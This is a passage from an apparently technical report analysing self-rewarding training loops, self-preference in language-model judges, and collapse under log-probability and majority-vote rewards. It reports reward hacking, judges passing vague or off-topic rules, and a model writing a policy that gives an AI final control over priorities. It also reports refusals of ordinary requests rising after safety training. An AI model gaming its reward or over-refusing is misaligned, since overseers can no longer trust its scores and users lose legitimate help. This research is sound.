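This works well when a formula can compute the score. In one test, the model simulated flips of named coins and stated each coin's chance of heads. The reward was the log-likelihood of the simulated flips given the stated chance. If 70 of 100 flips are heads, a stated chance of 0.7 earns −0.61 per flip, and a noncommittal 0.5 earns less, −0.69. For coins that the researchers had kept out of this training, the $R^2$ between stated and simulated chances rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

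No such formula exists for rules about safety, so Pres and colleagues used the language model itself, Llama 3.1 8B, as the judge. Without precautions, the model's rules often collapsed to "be safe" for every kind of request. Almost any response can count as consistent with that rule, because the same model decides what "safe" means. The self-score is then high and training has little to correct, but users cannot tell from the rule which requests the model will refuse.

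As safeguards, the researchers asked for concrete conditions under which the model would refuse, and averaged the verdicts of eight judging prompts with opposed moral outlooks. When training changed the responses, they also added a reward that discouraged needless refusals. The judge for that reward ran on the model's original weights, so training could not change it.

The safeguards did not fully remove the problem. One request was for a company policy that gave an AI assistant final control over which projects to prioritise. The original model wrote the policy, and all eight judges found this inconsistent with its stated rule. After training that adjusted only the rules, the model still wrote such a policy. Its new rule for requests about human control of AI was that it would not explain how to hack credit card systems, describe suicide methods or give instructions for physical harm. All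 eight judges now found the response consistent, although their instructions told them to reject any rule that did not address the request.

On average, though, the rules did become more informative. Pres and colleagues gave them to Google's Gemini, which wrote new requests that the rules implied the model being trained would refuse. That model refused 36% of these before the rules were trained and 92% afterwards. Training the responses instead reduced the success rate of harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test, from 15.0% to 0.5%, but raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1% to 10%.

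The method also needs both requests that the model complies with and requests that it refuses. Another model, Qwen3-8B, complied with nearly everything in the training set, so its responses gave little information about when it would refuse. A vague rule and a precise one could then get the same score.

### Do models favour their own answers?

A model may rate its own answers highly because they are good, so a high rating alone does not show bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with reference judgments of their quality and counts only the difference as self-preference.

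In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges on tasks where a program can check each requirement, such as whether a text avoids commas or code passes a test. They measured how often a judge passes an answer that fails a requirement, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The table shows four of their twelve judges, with 95% intervals in brackets.

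| Judge | Following instructions | Code | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |

The medical figures are less certain because no program can check the advice, and the reference was a majority vote of five language models. Still, self-preference varies with the judge and the task, and some judges grade their own answers more harshly than those of other models. *UDA* (2025) found a similar spread when models compared answers in pairs, with self-bias ranging from −38% to +90%.

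GPT-5's ratio of 20 on code is large, but it compares two fairly small error rates, since its verdicts on code were 97% accurate. The ratio also need not reflect favouritism, because a model that misreads a problem may write a wrong program and then judge it correct because of the same misreading. This would still do harm in a self-judging loop, since the judge would tend to miss the errors that the policy makes most often.

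Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was much worse when judges compared two answers side by side than when they scored each one separately, which is the method Yuan and colleagues used. A vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

These ratios do not measure judge sensitivity directly. In most self-judging loops, one model writes all the answers that compete in a round, so an equal bonus for its own work changes no winner. The harm comes from a judge whose preferences follow the model's habits as they change. To detect this, developers could let two versions of a model from the same loop grade each other's answers. Let $a_1$ be the number of points by which version 1 scores its own answers above those of version 2, and let $a_2$ be the corresponding number for version 2. If training leaves the judge unchanged, $a_1+a_2=0$, because whatever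 one version gains the other loses. In the one-number example,

$$s=\frac{a_1+a_2}{(\theta_1-\theta_2)^2}.$$

The judge's constant bias, its general leniency and the best length all cancel in the sum. If the versions that write 200 and 300 words give their own answers advantages of 0.4 and 0.5 points, the lean is 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 points. This formula follows from the example and is not an established measure. Real answers differ in much more than length, but a positive sum would still show that the judge has moved towards the model's own answers.

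### A judge that improved

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a judge alongside the model for ten rounds, and both improved. In their loop, a Challenger writes tasks that are hard for a Solver, the Solver learns to answer them, and a Judge scores the answers. The Challenger and Solver start from the same small Qwen3 model. The Judge stays frozen while the other two train, then trains on new preference pairs.

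The winner in each of those pairs is set by how the pair is built, not by the Judge's own scores. In half of them, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's attempt at the same task, since only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the other half, the Challenger splits a task into easier parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. The combined answer counts as better than the Solver's direct one.

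On RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, the Judge's accuracy rose from 92.61% to 93.95%. Most of the gain came from hard pairs, in which the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy on those rose from 85.1% to 89.9%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell from 97.4% to 96.7%. The Judge therefore relied less on style than before, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were drifting towards polished but empty answers.

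The improved Judge also helped the Solver:

| Average score of the 4-billion-parameter model | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| With a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| With a Judge that trains too | 54.4 | 20.8 |

Training with a frozen Judge achieved most of the progress but levelled off after about three rounds, while the full system kept improving through the tenth. R-Zero, a competing method that rewards agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, peaked after two rounds. The gains were much smaller with another starting model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose overall average rose only from 30.6 to 31.7.

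The Judge had two advantages over a model that grades itself. It started as a trained reward model from the Skywork series, separate from the Solver and already accurate. And its new labels came from how the answers were produced, which lenient grading could not directly change.

Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 check those labels. In the first round, it agreed with 87.9% of the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger, but with only 21.1% of those that favoured the combined answers. The Judge trained on equal numbers of each, so only about 55% of its labels were right by this standard. The combined answers improved as the Solver did. They won more than half of the comparisons from round four, and later 70% to 80%, while agreement with the labels that favoured the Solver over the Challenger fell to about 66%.

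The Judge also still influences its own training indirectly. The Solver is trained to produce answers that the Judge rates highly, and those answers then count as winners in the Judge's next training set. If the Solver found a trick that the Judge overrates, these labels could strengthen the Judge's preference for it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, warn that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other often settle on shared blind spots. The gains on hard pairs suggest that style was not such a blind spot in *J-Zero*, at least over ten rounds. Chu and colleagues leave to future work a version in which one language model plays all three roles and judges through a prompt.

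## A model rewarded by its own confidence

Instead of using a grading prompt, Fu and colleagues reward each answer with its log-probability under the current model. An answer with probability 0.40 scores $\log 0.40=-0.92$, and an answer that the model is certain to give scores 0, the maximum. The resulting training loop is simple enough to solve exactly.

### The power-law update

With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and for the reward $\log\pi_t(y)$ this factor is $\pi_t(y)^{1/\beta}$. Write $b=1/\beta$ for the weight of the reward against the penalty (no relation to the bias $b$ in the one-number example). One round is then

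$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\pi_t(y)^{b}.$$

Fu and colleagues use the current model as the reference, so each round raises every probability to the power $1+b$ and rescales. Their paper derives this for the first round. This report derives the formulas for later rounds and for a fixed reference by repeating the step.

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question: a wrong one with probability 0.40, the right one with 0.35 and another wrong one with 0.25. With $b=1$, each round squares the probabilities.

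| Round | Favourite (wrong) | Right answer | Third answer (wrong) | Self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | −1.08 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.355 | 0.181 | −1.03 |
| 2 | 0.575 | 0.337 | 0.088 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.732 | 0.251 | 0.017 | −0.65 |
| 4 | 0.894 | 0.106 | <0.001 | −0.34 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.014 | <0.001 | −0.07 |

The self-score rises in every round. Accuracy rises slightly in the first round, because the third answer loses more probability than the favourite gains, and then falls towards zero. The right answer starts at 0.875 times the probability of the favourite, and each round squares that ratio, so the right answer never catches up.

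A policy is stable under this update only if all the answers it ever gives are equally likely. An even three-way split would be stable, but any small imbalance would grow until one answer had all the probability.

### Fixing the reference or the judge

If the reference stays fixed at the starting model, each round multiplies $\pi_0$ by $\pi_t^{\,b}$. A policy equal to $\pi_0$ raised to the power $a$ therefore becomes $\pi_0$ raised to the power $1+ba$. With $b=0.5$ the powers are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2. For any $b$ below 1, the loop settles at

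$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)^{1/(1-b)},$$

where $b$ plays the part that the lean $s$ played in the factor $1/(1-s)$. In the example, $b=0.5$ gives final probabilities of 0.46, 0.36 and 0.18. The wrong answer is still ahead, but the model keeps giving the others. With $b=0.9$ the power is 10, and the favourite ends up with 0.79. If $b$ is 1 or more, the power grows without limit and the favourite takes everything. A fixed reference therefore preserves variety only if the KL weight $\beta$ is above 1.

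Developers could also freeze the judge, so that the starting model scores every round. The table shows the power of $\pi_0$ that each combination reaches.

| | Frozen judge | Current model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference | $1+b$ | $1/(1-b)$ if $b<1$, otherwise no limit |
| Current model as reference | $1+bt$ after $t$ rounds, no limit | $(1+b)^t$ after $t$ rounds, no limit |

Freezing the judge does not prevent collapse if the reference moves, because the judge gives the same response the highest reward every round and the shifts toward that response accumulate.

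This reward does have one advantage over a grading prompt: the judge cannot become more lenient about everything, because the model's probabilities must add up to one. The extra term in the gradient of the self-score, which raised the grades of unchanged answers in other loops, is here

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=0.$$

A stop-gradient on the judge therefore changes nothing. With a fixed reference and $b<1$, the stable policy is also the performative optimum, but its most likely answer can still be wrong.

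### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (*Self-Improvement in Language Models*, 2024) had already studied a single round of this kind, with the starting model as a frozen judge. They asked how a model could improve by training on its own output, which contains no new information. They proposed that some of the information already in a model is hard to extract. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely of all possible answers is NP-hard in the worst case, so no efficient general method is known. A model may therefore rarely produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

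They use "sharpening" to mean training that moves probability towards such answers. On nearly all prompts, a sharpened model gives nearly all its probability to the starting model's most likely answer. One way to sharpen a model is to sample many answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one for each, and fine-tune the model on the answers kept.

The number of samples this takes depends on how rarely the model produces its favourite. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, which Fu and colleagues extend to every round under the name policy condition number:

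$$C_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t\big(y_t^*(x)\mid x\big)}\right].$$

Here $y_t^*(x)$ is the current model's most likely answer to prompt $x$. The lowest possible value of $C_t$ is 1, which occurs when the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. In the three-answer example, $C_t$ falls from 2.5 to 1.37 in three rounds. It can be very large for long answers. If the most likely answer is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each token has probability 0.9, $C_t$ is about 38,000.

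### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem of Fu and colleagues concerns a single round. It counts a prompt as a failure if the updated model gives its favourite answer a probability of at most one half. For some hard problems, they argue, any method that uses $n$ samples must have a failure rate of at least about

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_0\,\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training can choose from. In their construction, most prompts reveal nothing useful. On the others, the starting model spreads its probability over many answers, with the favourite only about twice as likely as each of the rest, so a method needs many samples to identify it. Quadrupling the samples halves the bound.

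As worded, this cannot hold for every method. A method could ignore the samples and train the model to answer "yes" to every prompt, which would make the model fully confident in its favourite each time. The corresponding bound by Huang and colleagues avoids this problem because it requires confidence in the starting model's favourite.

The threshold of one half comes from greedy decoding, which builds an answer by choosing the most likely token at each step. Greedy decoding always finds the favourite if its probability is above one half, but otherwise may miss it. Suppose that in the three-answer example the favourite begins with "No" and the other two answers begin with "Yes". At first "Yes" has a total probability of 0.60, so greedy decoding chooses it and then gives the right answer. After two rounds "No" has a probability of 0.575, so greedy decoding gives the favourite, which is wrong.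 By the theorem's definition, training has still turned a failure into a success, because greedy decoding now finds the favourite.

*Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws a related distinction between sharpening whole answers and sharpening each next-token choice, which is what a low sampling temperature does. In this example, squaring the probabilities at each choice would put the right answer ahead, 0.46 to 0.31.

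The main theorem covers $T$ rounds. With high probability,

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{m\,\delta\sqrt n}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}}+\frac{\sqrt{C_0}}{\big(1+\sqrt{n\,p_{\min}}\big)^{(T-1)/2}}\right].$$

The left side is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its favourite a probability of at most $1-\delta$. On the right, $n$ is the number of samples per round, $p_{\min}$ is the favourite's lowest probability on any prompt in any round, and the margin $m$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up. The sign $\lesssim$ means that constants and logarithmic factors are omitted.

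The second term in the brackets depends on the starting model through $C_0$ and shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start.

The bound supports much less than that. Because $p_{\min}$ covers round 0 as well, the starting model's favourite has at least that probability on every prompt, so $C_0\le 1/p_{\min}$. The fading term is therefore no larger than the permanent one even after a single round, and all later rounds together can at most halve the bound. Fu and colleagues also give a formula for the number of rounds needed to make the starting model's influence negligible, but its numerator, $\log(p_{\min}C_0)$, is never positive.

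The permanent term also depends on the starting model. Under the exact update, the favourite gains probability in every round and its lead over the runner-up widens, so $p_{\min}$ and $m$ are the starting model's lowest confidence and narrowest lead.

### How fading dependence fits with lock-in

Fu and colleagues describe the loop as a contraction, but the contraction applies to their bound on the condition number $C_t$, which measures how confident a model is, not which answer it prefers. For example, a second model might give the same wrong answer as the model above with probability 0.35 and the right answer with probability 0.40. Both models start with $C_0=2.5$, and their condition numbers stay equal as they approach 1, but the first model becomes certain of the wrong answer and the second becomes certain of the right one. At first, moving 0.05 of the probability would turn one policy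 into the other. After three rounds with $b=1$ it would take 0.48, and eventually all of it.

The proof relies on lock-in. To show that the new model is confident, Fu and colleagues first bound the share of prompts on which it gives too little probability to the previous model's favourite. On all other prompts, the old favourite remains the favourite if $\delta$ is below one half.

The theorem also assumes very strong sharpening, because it requires a KL weight $\beta$ of at most about $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 samples per round, that is roughly $\beta=0.01$, or $b=100$. One exact round would then raise the probabilities to the power 101, leaving the right answer in the example with a probability of about one in a million.

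Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit any outside preference. No outside information enters in the later rounds either, though they describe those rounds as efficient learning. If model collapse means that nearly all the probability concentrates on one answer, the theorem guarantees it, although they present the result as a safeguard against it.

### When the favourite is right

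The guarantee implies something about true quality only if the starting model's favourite is usually right. Huang and colleagues call this the "tacit assumption" of their approach. If the favourite is right on a share $A$ of prompts, accuracy approaches $A$ as the model concentrates on its favourites.

Suppose a model gives three possible answers to each of 100 questions probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The most probable answer is right on 60 questions, and the second most probable is right on the other 40. Sampled answers are right 38% of the time at first, and 60% after enough rounds of training with a moving reference. This gain of 22 percentage points requires no outside information. But the model is now almost certain of a wrong answer on 40 questions, and further rounds cannot correct them.

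There is good evidence that likely answers are often right. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on tasks such as maths and logic, sampling 50 answers per question and keeping the most probable one. This always beat a single random sample, and often beat greedy decoding. Fine-tuning on the selected answers raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% relative to greedy decoding on one set of maths problems, and by 2% on an easier set. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers fine-tuned only on promising combinations of model and task and reported results for the best version saved during training.

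*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) did no training. It aimed to sample answers from a model's own distribution raised to a power, and it matched a leading reinforcement learning method on reasoning tasks. However, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that such samplers do not get close to the powered distribution with a realistic amount of compute. Picking the best of several ordinary samples gave most of the benefit. When they fine-tuned models to match the powered distribution, which is what one round of the exact update does, the gains were noisy and limited to certain models and tasks.

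Training on one problem at a time shows lock-in more directly. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using its average log-probability as the reward. Its greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three of them.

Confidence may also become a worse guide to correctness after other kinds of training. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model trained with rewards for correct final answers. Its confidence at key points in its reasoning rose whether the answer was right or wrong, but by the end of training it was higher when the answer was wrong.

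Concentration is a problem even when developers have an outside way to check answers, because the samples may not include a right one. In the three-answer example, the chance that ten samples include the right answer falls from 99% at the start to 94% after three rounds and 13% after five. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) similarly warns that sharpening can harm methods that combine many samples, because they need some variety.

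### Likely text that answers nothing

The likely answers may tend to be good among those a model normally writes, but training can find other kinds of likely answers. Total log-probability favours short answers, since every extra token lowers it. Huang and colleagues saw this with GPT-3.5 on maths problems, where choosing from more samples favoured short answers that left out the reasoning. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage but rewards repetition, because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it recurs.

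Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, observed this with a frozen judge. They trained models on requests with added constraints that a program can check, such as using exactly five numbers. Models rewarded only for meeting the constraints did so but neglected the request. To correct this, they tried adding a bonus for answers that were likely under the starting model given the request alone. The table shows results for Qwen3-1.7B, with GPT-5.6 Sol rating how well each answer dealt with the request.

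| Reward | Constraints met | Quality (1–10) | Average log-probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.2% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Constraints and likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| Constraints and limited bonus | 28.8% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The bonus made answers far more likely but worse than without it. They were long and repetitive, and the share of distinct pairs among neighbouring tokens fell from 71% to 18%. The limited version gives a fixed bonus only when an answer's likelihood is within a range. The range runs from the likelihood of the starting model's answer to the request with its constraints up to the likelihood of its answer to the request alone. Answers above the range get nothing, even if they meet the constraints. This version kept quality at its original level, though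 the model met fewer constraints than with the other rewards.

The reward can also favour a wrong answer when the model can word the right one in several ways. Suppose the answers with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25 are two wordings of the right answer. The model is then right 60% of the time at first, but the wrong answer is the most likely single text, so after three rounds with $b=1$ the model is right only 27% of the time. A reward based on final answers instead of exact texts would have favoured the right one.

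## A model rewarded for agreeing with its own majority

A reward based on final answers needs a way to decide which answer is correct. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which samples many answers to a problem from the model and treats the most common final answer as correct. Each sample that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The method needs problems but no answer key, so developers can train a model on the same test they will use to evaluate it.

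With 64 samples, voting picks the right answer in the last example about 95% of the time, because it counts the two wordings of that answer together. If all three texts were different answers, the most likely one, which is wrong, would usually win.

The judge in this loop is the majority vote of the current policy's samples, so it changes whenever the policy does. The self-score is the average share of samples that match the majority. Any policy that always gives the same final answer to each problem gets the highest possible self-score, 1, so it is both performatively stable and a performative optimum, even if its answers are wrong.

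Zuo and colleagues updated the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each sample's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all samples agree, every difference is zero, so the problem no longer changes the model.

Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a difficult maths competition, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the MATH-500 problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Single answers from the trained model were right more often than majority votes of the untrained one on the tests where Zuo and colleagues made this comparison, so training had done more than copy the initial votes.

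### Mostly wrong labels, mostly right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards matched what a true answer key would have given. A reward can be right even when the majority answer is wrong, because a wrong answer that differs from the majority answer still earns 0, as it should.

Suppose a model answers a problem 64 times. One wrong answer appears 7 times, the right answer appears once, and the other 56 samples are scattered over other wrong answers. The vote picks the wrong answer that appears 7 times, so those 7 samples are wrongly rewarded and the one right sample gets nothing. The other 56 samples correctly get nothing, so 87.5% of the rewards are right. If the vote gives the correct label on 37% of problems and the rest look like this one, the share of correct rewards across all problems is 0.37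 × 100% + 0.63 × 87.5%, or about 92%.

When the label is wrong, the share of correct rewards is $1-m-r$, where $m$ is the share of samples that give the majority answer and $r$ is the share that give the correct one. This share is high when the answers are scattered, as they were for the untrained model, whose most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. But a high share of correct rewards is a poor guide to what the model learns from such a problem, because all the positive rewards go to a wrong answer and the correct answer is treated as a failure. As the model settles on the wrong answer, $m$ grows towards 1 and the share of correct rewards falls towards zero.

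### Three regimes on one problem

He et al. show that when updates are exact and the current model is the reference, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts with probability 0.40 and wins every vote rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds. Unlike the log-probability reward, the majority reward doesn't change the relative probabilities of different wordings of the winning answer.

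Developers often try to prevent such a collapse by adding exploration, meaning any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) works out how strong the exploration has to be. The paper describes training on a single problem as a continuous flow, the limit of many tiny updates. The problem has $n$ possible answers with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$, which the model sets through logits $z_i$, numbers that become probabilities after exponentiating and rescaling.

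To get exact results, they replace the majority reward with a smoother one: answer $i$ earns $p_i$, the probability that another sample agrees with it. With smoothing towards the uniform policy, in which all answers are equally likely, each logit moves at the speed

$$\dot z_i \;=\; p_i\,(p_i-S)\;+\;c\,\Big(\frac1n-p_i\Big),\qquad S=\sum_j p_j^2 .$$

$S$ is the average reward, so the first term raises the probability of answers that are more popular than this average and lowers the probability of the others. The second term pulls every answer's probability towards $1/n$ with strength $c$.

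Now take a policy that gives one leading answer the probability $M$ and divides the rest equally among the others. Setting the speeds to zero shows that, apart from the uniform policy, such a policy is at rest only when

$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M).$$

As $M$ goes from $1/n$ to $\tfrac12$, the required $c$ rises from $1/n$ to $n/(4(n-1))$, then falls to zero as $M$ approaches 1. Hwang and Hwang prove that the resting points are stable when $M$ is above one half and unstable when it is below. The uniform policy is stable when $c$ exceeds $1/n$. The two boundaries are therefore $1/n$ and $n/(4(n-1))$, which are 0.10 and about 0.28 with ten answers.

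| Smoothing, $n=10$ | Regime | Stable policies |
|---|---|---|
| $c=0.05$ | Below both boundaries | One answer at 95% |
| $c=0.20$ | Between them | One answer at 76%, or all ten at 10% |
| $c=0.30$ | Above both | All ten at 10% |

Between the boundaries, the outcome depends on the leader's starting share. At $c=0.20$, if the other answers start out equal, a leader that starts above 24% grows to 76%, while one that starts below 24% shrinks to 10%. A leader is easier to hold back early, when its share is small. This takes $c$ above 0.18 for a leader at 20% and above 0.27 for one at 40%. Above the upper boundary, every start leads to the same resting point, as under a contraction, but a policy at that point guesses at random.

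Smoothing can keep a right answer available. At $c=0.20$, each of the nine trailing answers ends up with a probability of 2.6%, so each has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples. But smoothing can't make a trailing answer the leader. The formula treats all answers alike, so if two answers ever had equal probabilities, those probabilities would change at the same rate and stay equal. A trailing answer would have to draw level with the leader before overtaking it, and under the flow it never does. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any reward and any exploration term that treat the answers alike. To overturn a wrong majority, training needs something that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, such as an outside check.

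The actual majority reward has a stronger effect than the smooth one. For ten answers and groups of 16 samples, Hwang and Hwang calculate its boundaries as 0.36 and 0.77 for policies where one answer leads and the others are equally likely. The smooth reward, computed from groups of the same size, has boundaries of 0.09 and 0.24.

### What a bonus for rare answers preserved

Another form of exploration adds a bonus of $-c\log(N/G)$ to the reward of a sample whose answer appears $N$ times in a group of $G$. Near collapse, a typical group with disagreement has $G-1$ samples of the leading answer and one of another. The lone sample gets a higher total reward than the others if $c\log(G-1)$ is greater than 1. For groups of 8, this requires $c$ to be above about 0.51.

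This holds if developers add the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In such a group of 8, the majority rewards have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division triples them. A bonus added after the division is not tripled, and its threshold near collapse is 1.55.

Hwang and Hwang tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 problems from MATH-500, which they chose so that the initial majority answer was wrong on half. They counted a problem as collapsed when one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. Without a bonus, 66% to 79% of the eligible problems had collapsed after 200 steps. A bonus of 0.6 kept that share below 2% when added before the division, but made almost no difference when added after it, with 62% to 77% collapsed.

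In the table, pass@1 is the accuracy of single samples, and pass@32 is the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples. The last column shows how often a separate reward model picked a correct answer from the 32 samples.

| | pass@1 | pass@32 | Separate model's choice from 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4% | – | 60.3% |
| Majority reward | 48.1% | 56.1% | 52.6% |
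| Majority reward with bonus | 36.5% | 71.0% | 56.9% |

The bonus kept correct answers among the samples but eliminated nearly all of the gain in pass@1. That gain had come from collapse, since the majority answer was correct on about half of these problems. Plain majority training was best for users who see one answer, while the untrained model was better than either trained model for users with a good outside judge.

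Average accuracy can hide the loss of right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment in which three models trained on their own majority answers lost the right answer on 21.6% of the problems and learned it on 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

### An early race between two answers

The flow of Hwang and Hwang uses exact averages, so the answer that starts in the lead always stays there. Real training uses only a few samples per problem, so the runner-up can overtake it by chance. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens.

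Suppose two answers are nearly tied. In a group of eight samples the runner-up may win the vote by chance, and the update then makes it more likely to win the next one. Once either answer has a clear lead, the votes rarely go against it and the lead keeps growing. If each answer has its own adjustable logit, the runner-up's chance of winning is approximately

$$\Pr\!\Big[\,Z>\frac{\zeta_0}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\,\Big],$$

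where $Z$ is a standard normal variable, $\zeta_0$ is the initial gap between the two log-probabilities and $\eta$ is the size of each training step. The constant $\bar\sigma$ measures the total noise from the votes, counting early votes more because training amplifies their effects. The approximation becomes exact as the steps shrink.

In one of the paper's examples, with groups of eight and a step size of $\eta=0.02$, the initial runner-up wins 30% of the time. By the formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce this to about 15%. With smaller steps, training averages over more votes before it settles, which favours the initial leader.

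In a neural network the answers share weights, so an update to one logit also moves the others. Most rounds push down the less likely answers. This also lowers whichever leading answer is more closely tied to them through the weights, which can make the second most likely answer the most likely. The simple formula ignores this effect and forecasts poorly. To fit the results, it would need a step 12 to 40 times larger than the real one.

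To account for it, Hwang and colleagues measured how the weights link the answers before training, then simulated how the answers compete on each question. They used 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions and three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The forecasts had no constants fitted to the outcomes, but they beat a statistical model fitted to those outcomes using the gap, the largest probability and the spread of the initial answers. Their Brier scores (the average squared error of the forecast probabilities) were 0.057 to 0.084 lower. Lock-in also lasted in the question sets trained for 300 steps, where none of the 1,792 settled answers later changed.

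Training many questions together changed the results considerably. In sets of 64, the initial leader won 68% of the time, close to the forecast of 67%, whereas the forecast for the same questions trained alone was 83%. A change of leader can be an improvement. For the smaller Qwen model, the leader was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions. But chance differences in sampling don't depend on which answer is correct. The tests also covered only single-token answers, without long reasoning or a KL penalty, so the forecasts may not apply to ordinary maths training.

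### Early gains and later collapse

He and colleagues followed majority training for much longer, training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems and testing it on three competitions. For a while it did at least as well as the same model trained with true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the majority reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. This is what $1-m-r$ predicts when a model concentrates on wrong answers.

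Four other rewards based on the model's own confidence also improved performance at first, then made it worse. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, which rewards next-token predictions that are far from uniform. The other three rewards led to very short or repetitive answers, as likelihood rewards had in other experiments. He and colleagues then tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and a run that combined the most stable choices collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

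Over 600 steps, training stayed stable on sets of 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on sets of 512 or more. Training directly on the 40 problems of one competition was also stable, which helps explain why Zuo and colleagues succeeded with small test sets. One explanation, suggested by He and colleagues, is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. GRPO may also contribute, because a problem stops producing updates once all its samples agree, so a set of 32 problems soon leaves little to train on.

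Training on a small set can be stable even when the labels are wrong. He et al. chose 32 problems on which the initial majority was almost always wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to these problems, but its scores on two competitions outside the training set improved.

How soon a model collapses depends heavily on the starting model. A base version of Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but for a Qwen model of the same size that had already trained on worked reasoning, more than 80% of rewards stayed correct throughout. He and colleagues use the Model Collapse Step, the training step at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, as an indicator. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with true answers. Developers could therefore use a short majority-vote run to choose a base model for reinforcement learning.

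With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models lasted 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training them all with true answers. However, three models failed early and four much later, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups. He and colleagues also say that the indicator needs no true labels. The training needs none, but finding the collapse step does, because they define a reward as right only if it matches the one that the true answer would have earned.

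### When wrong votes push in the right direction

In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, majority training raised majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. This could not have happened if training only strengthened the leading answer to each problem. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain the gain by looking at whole batches of problems.

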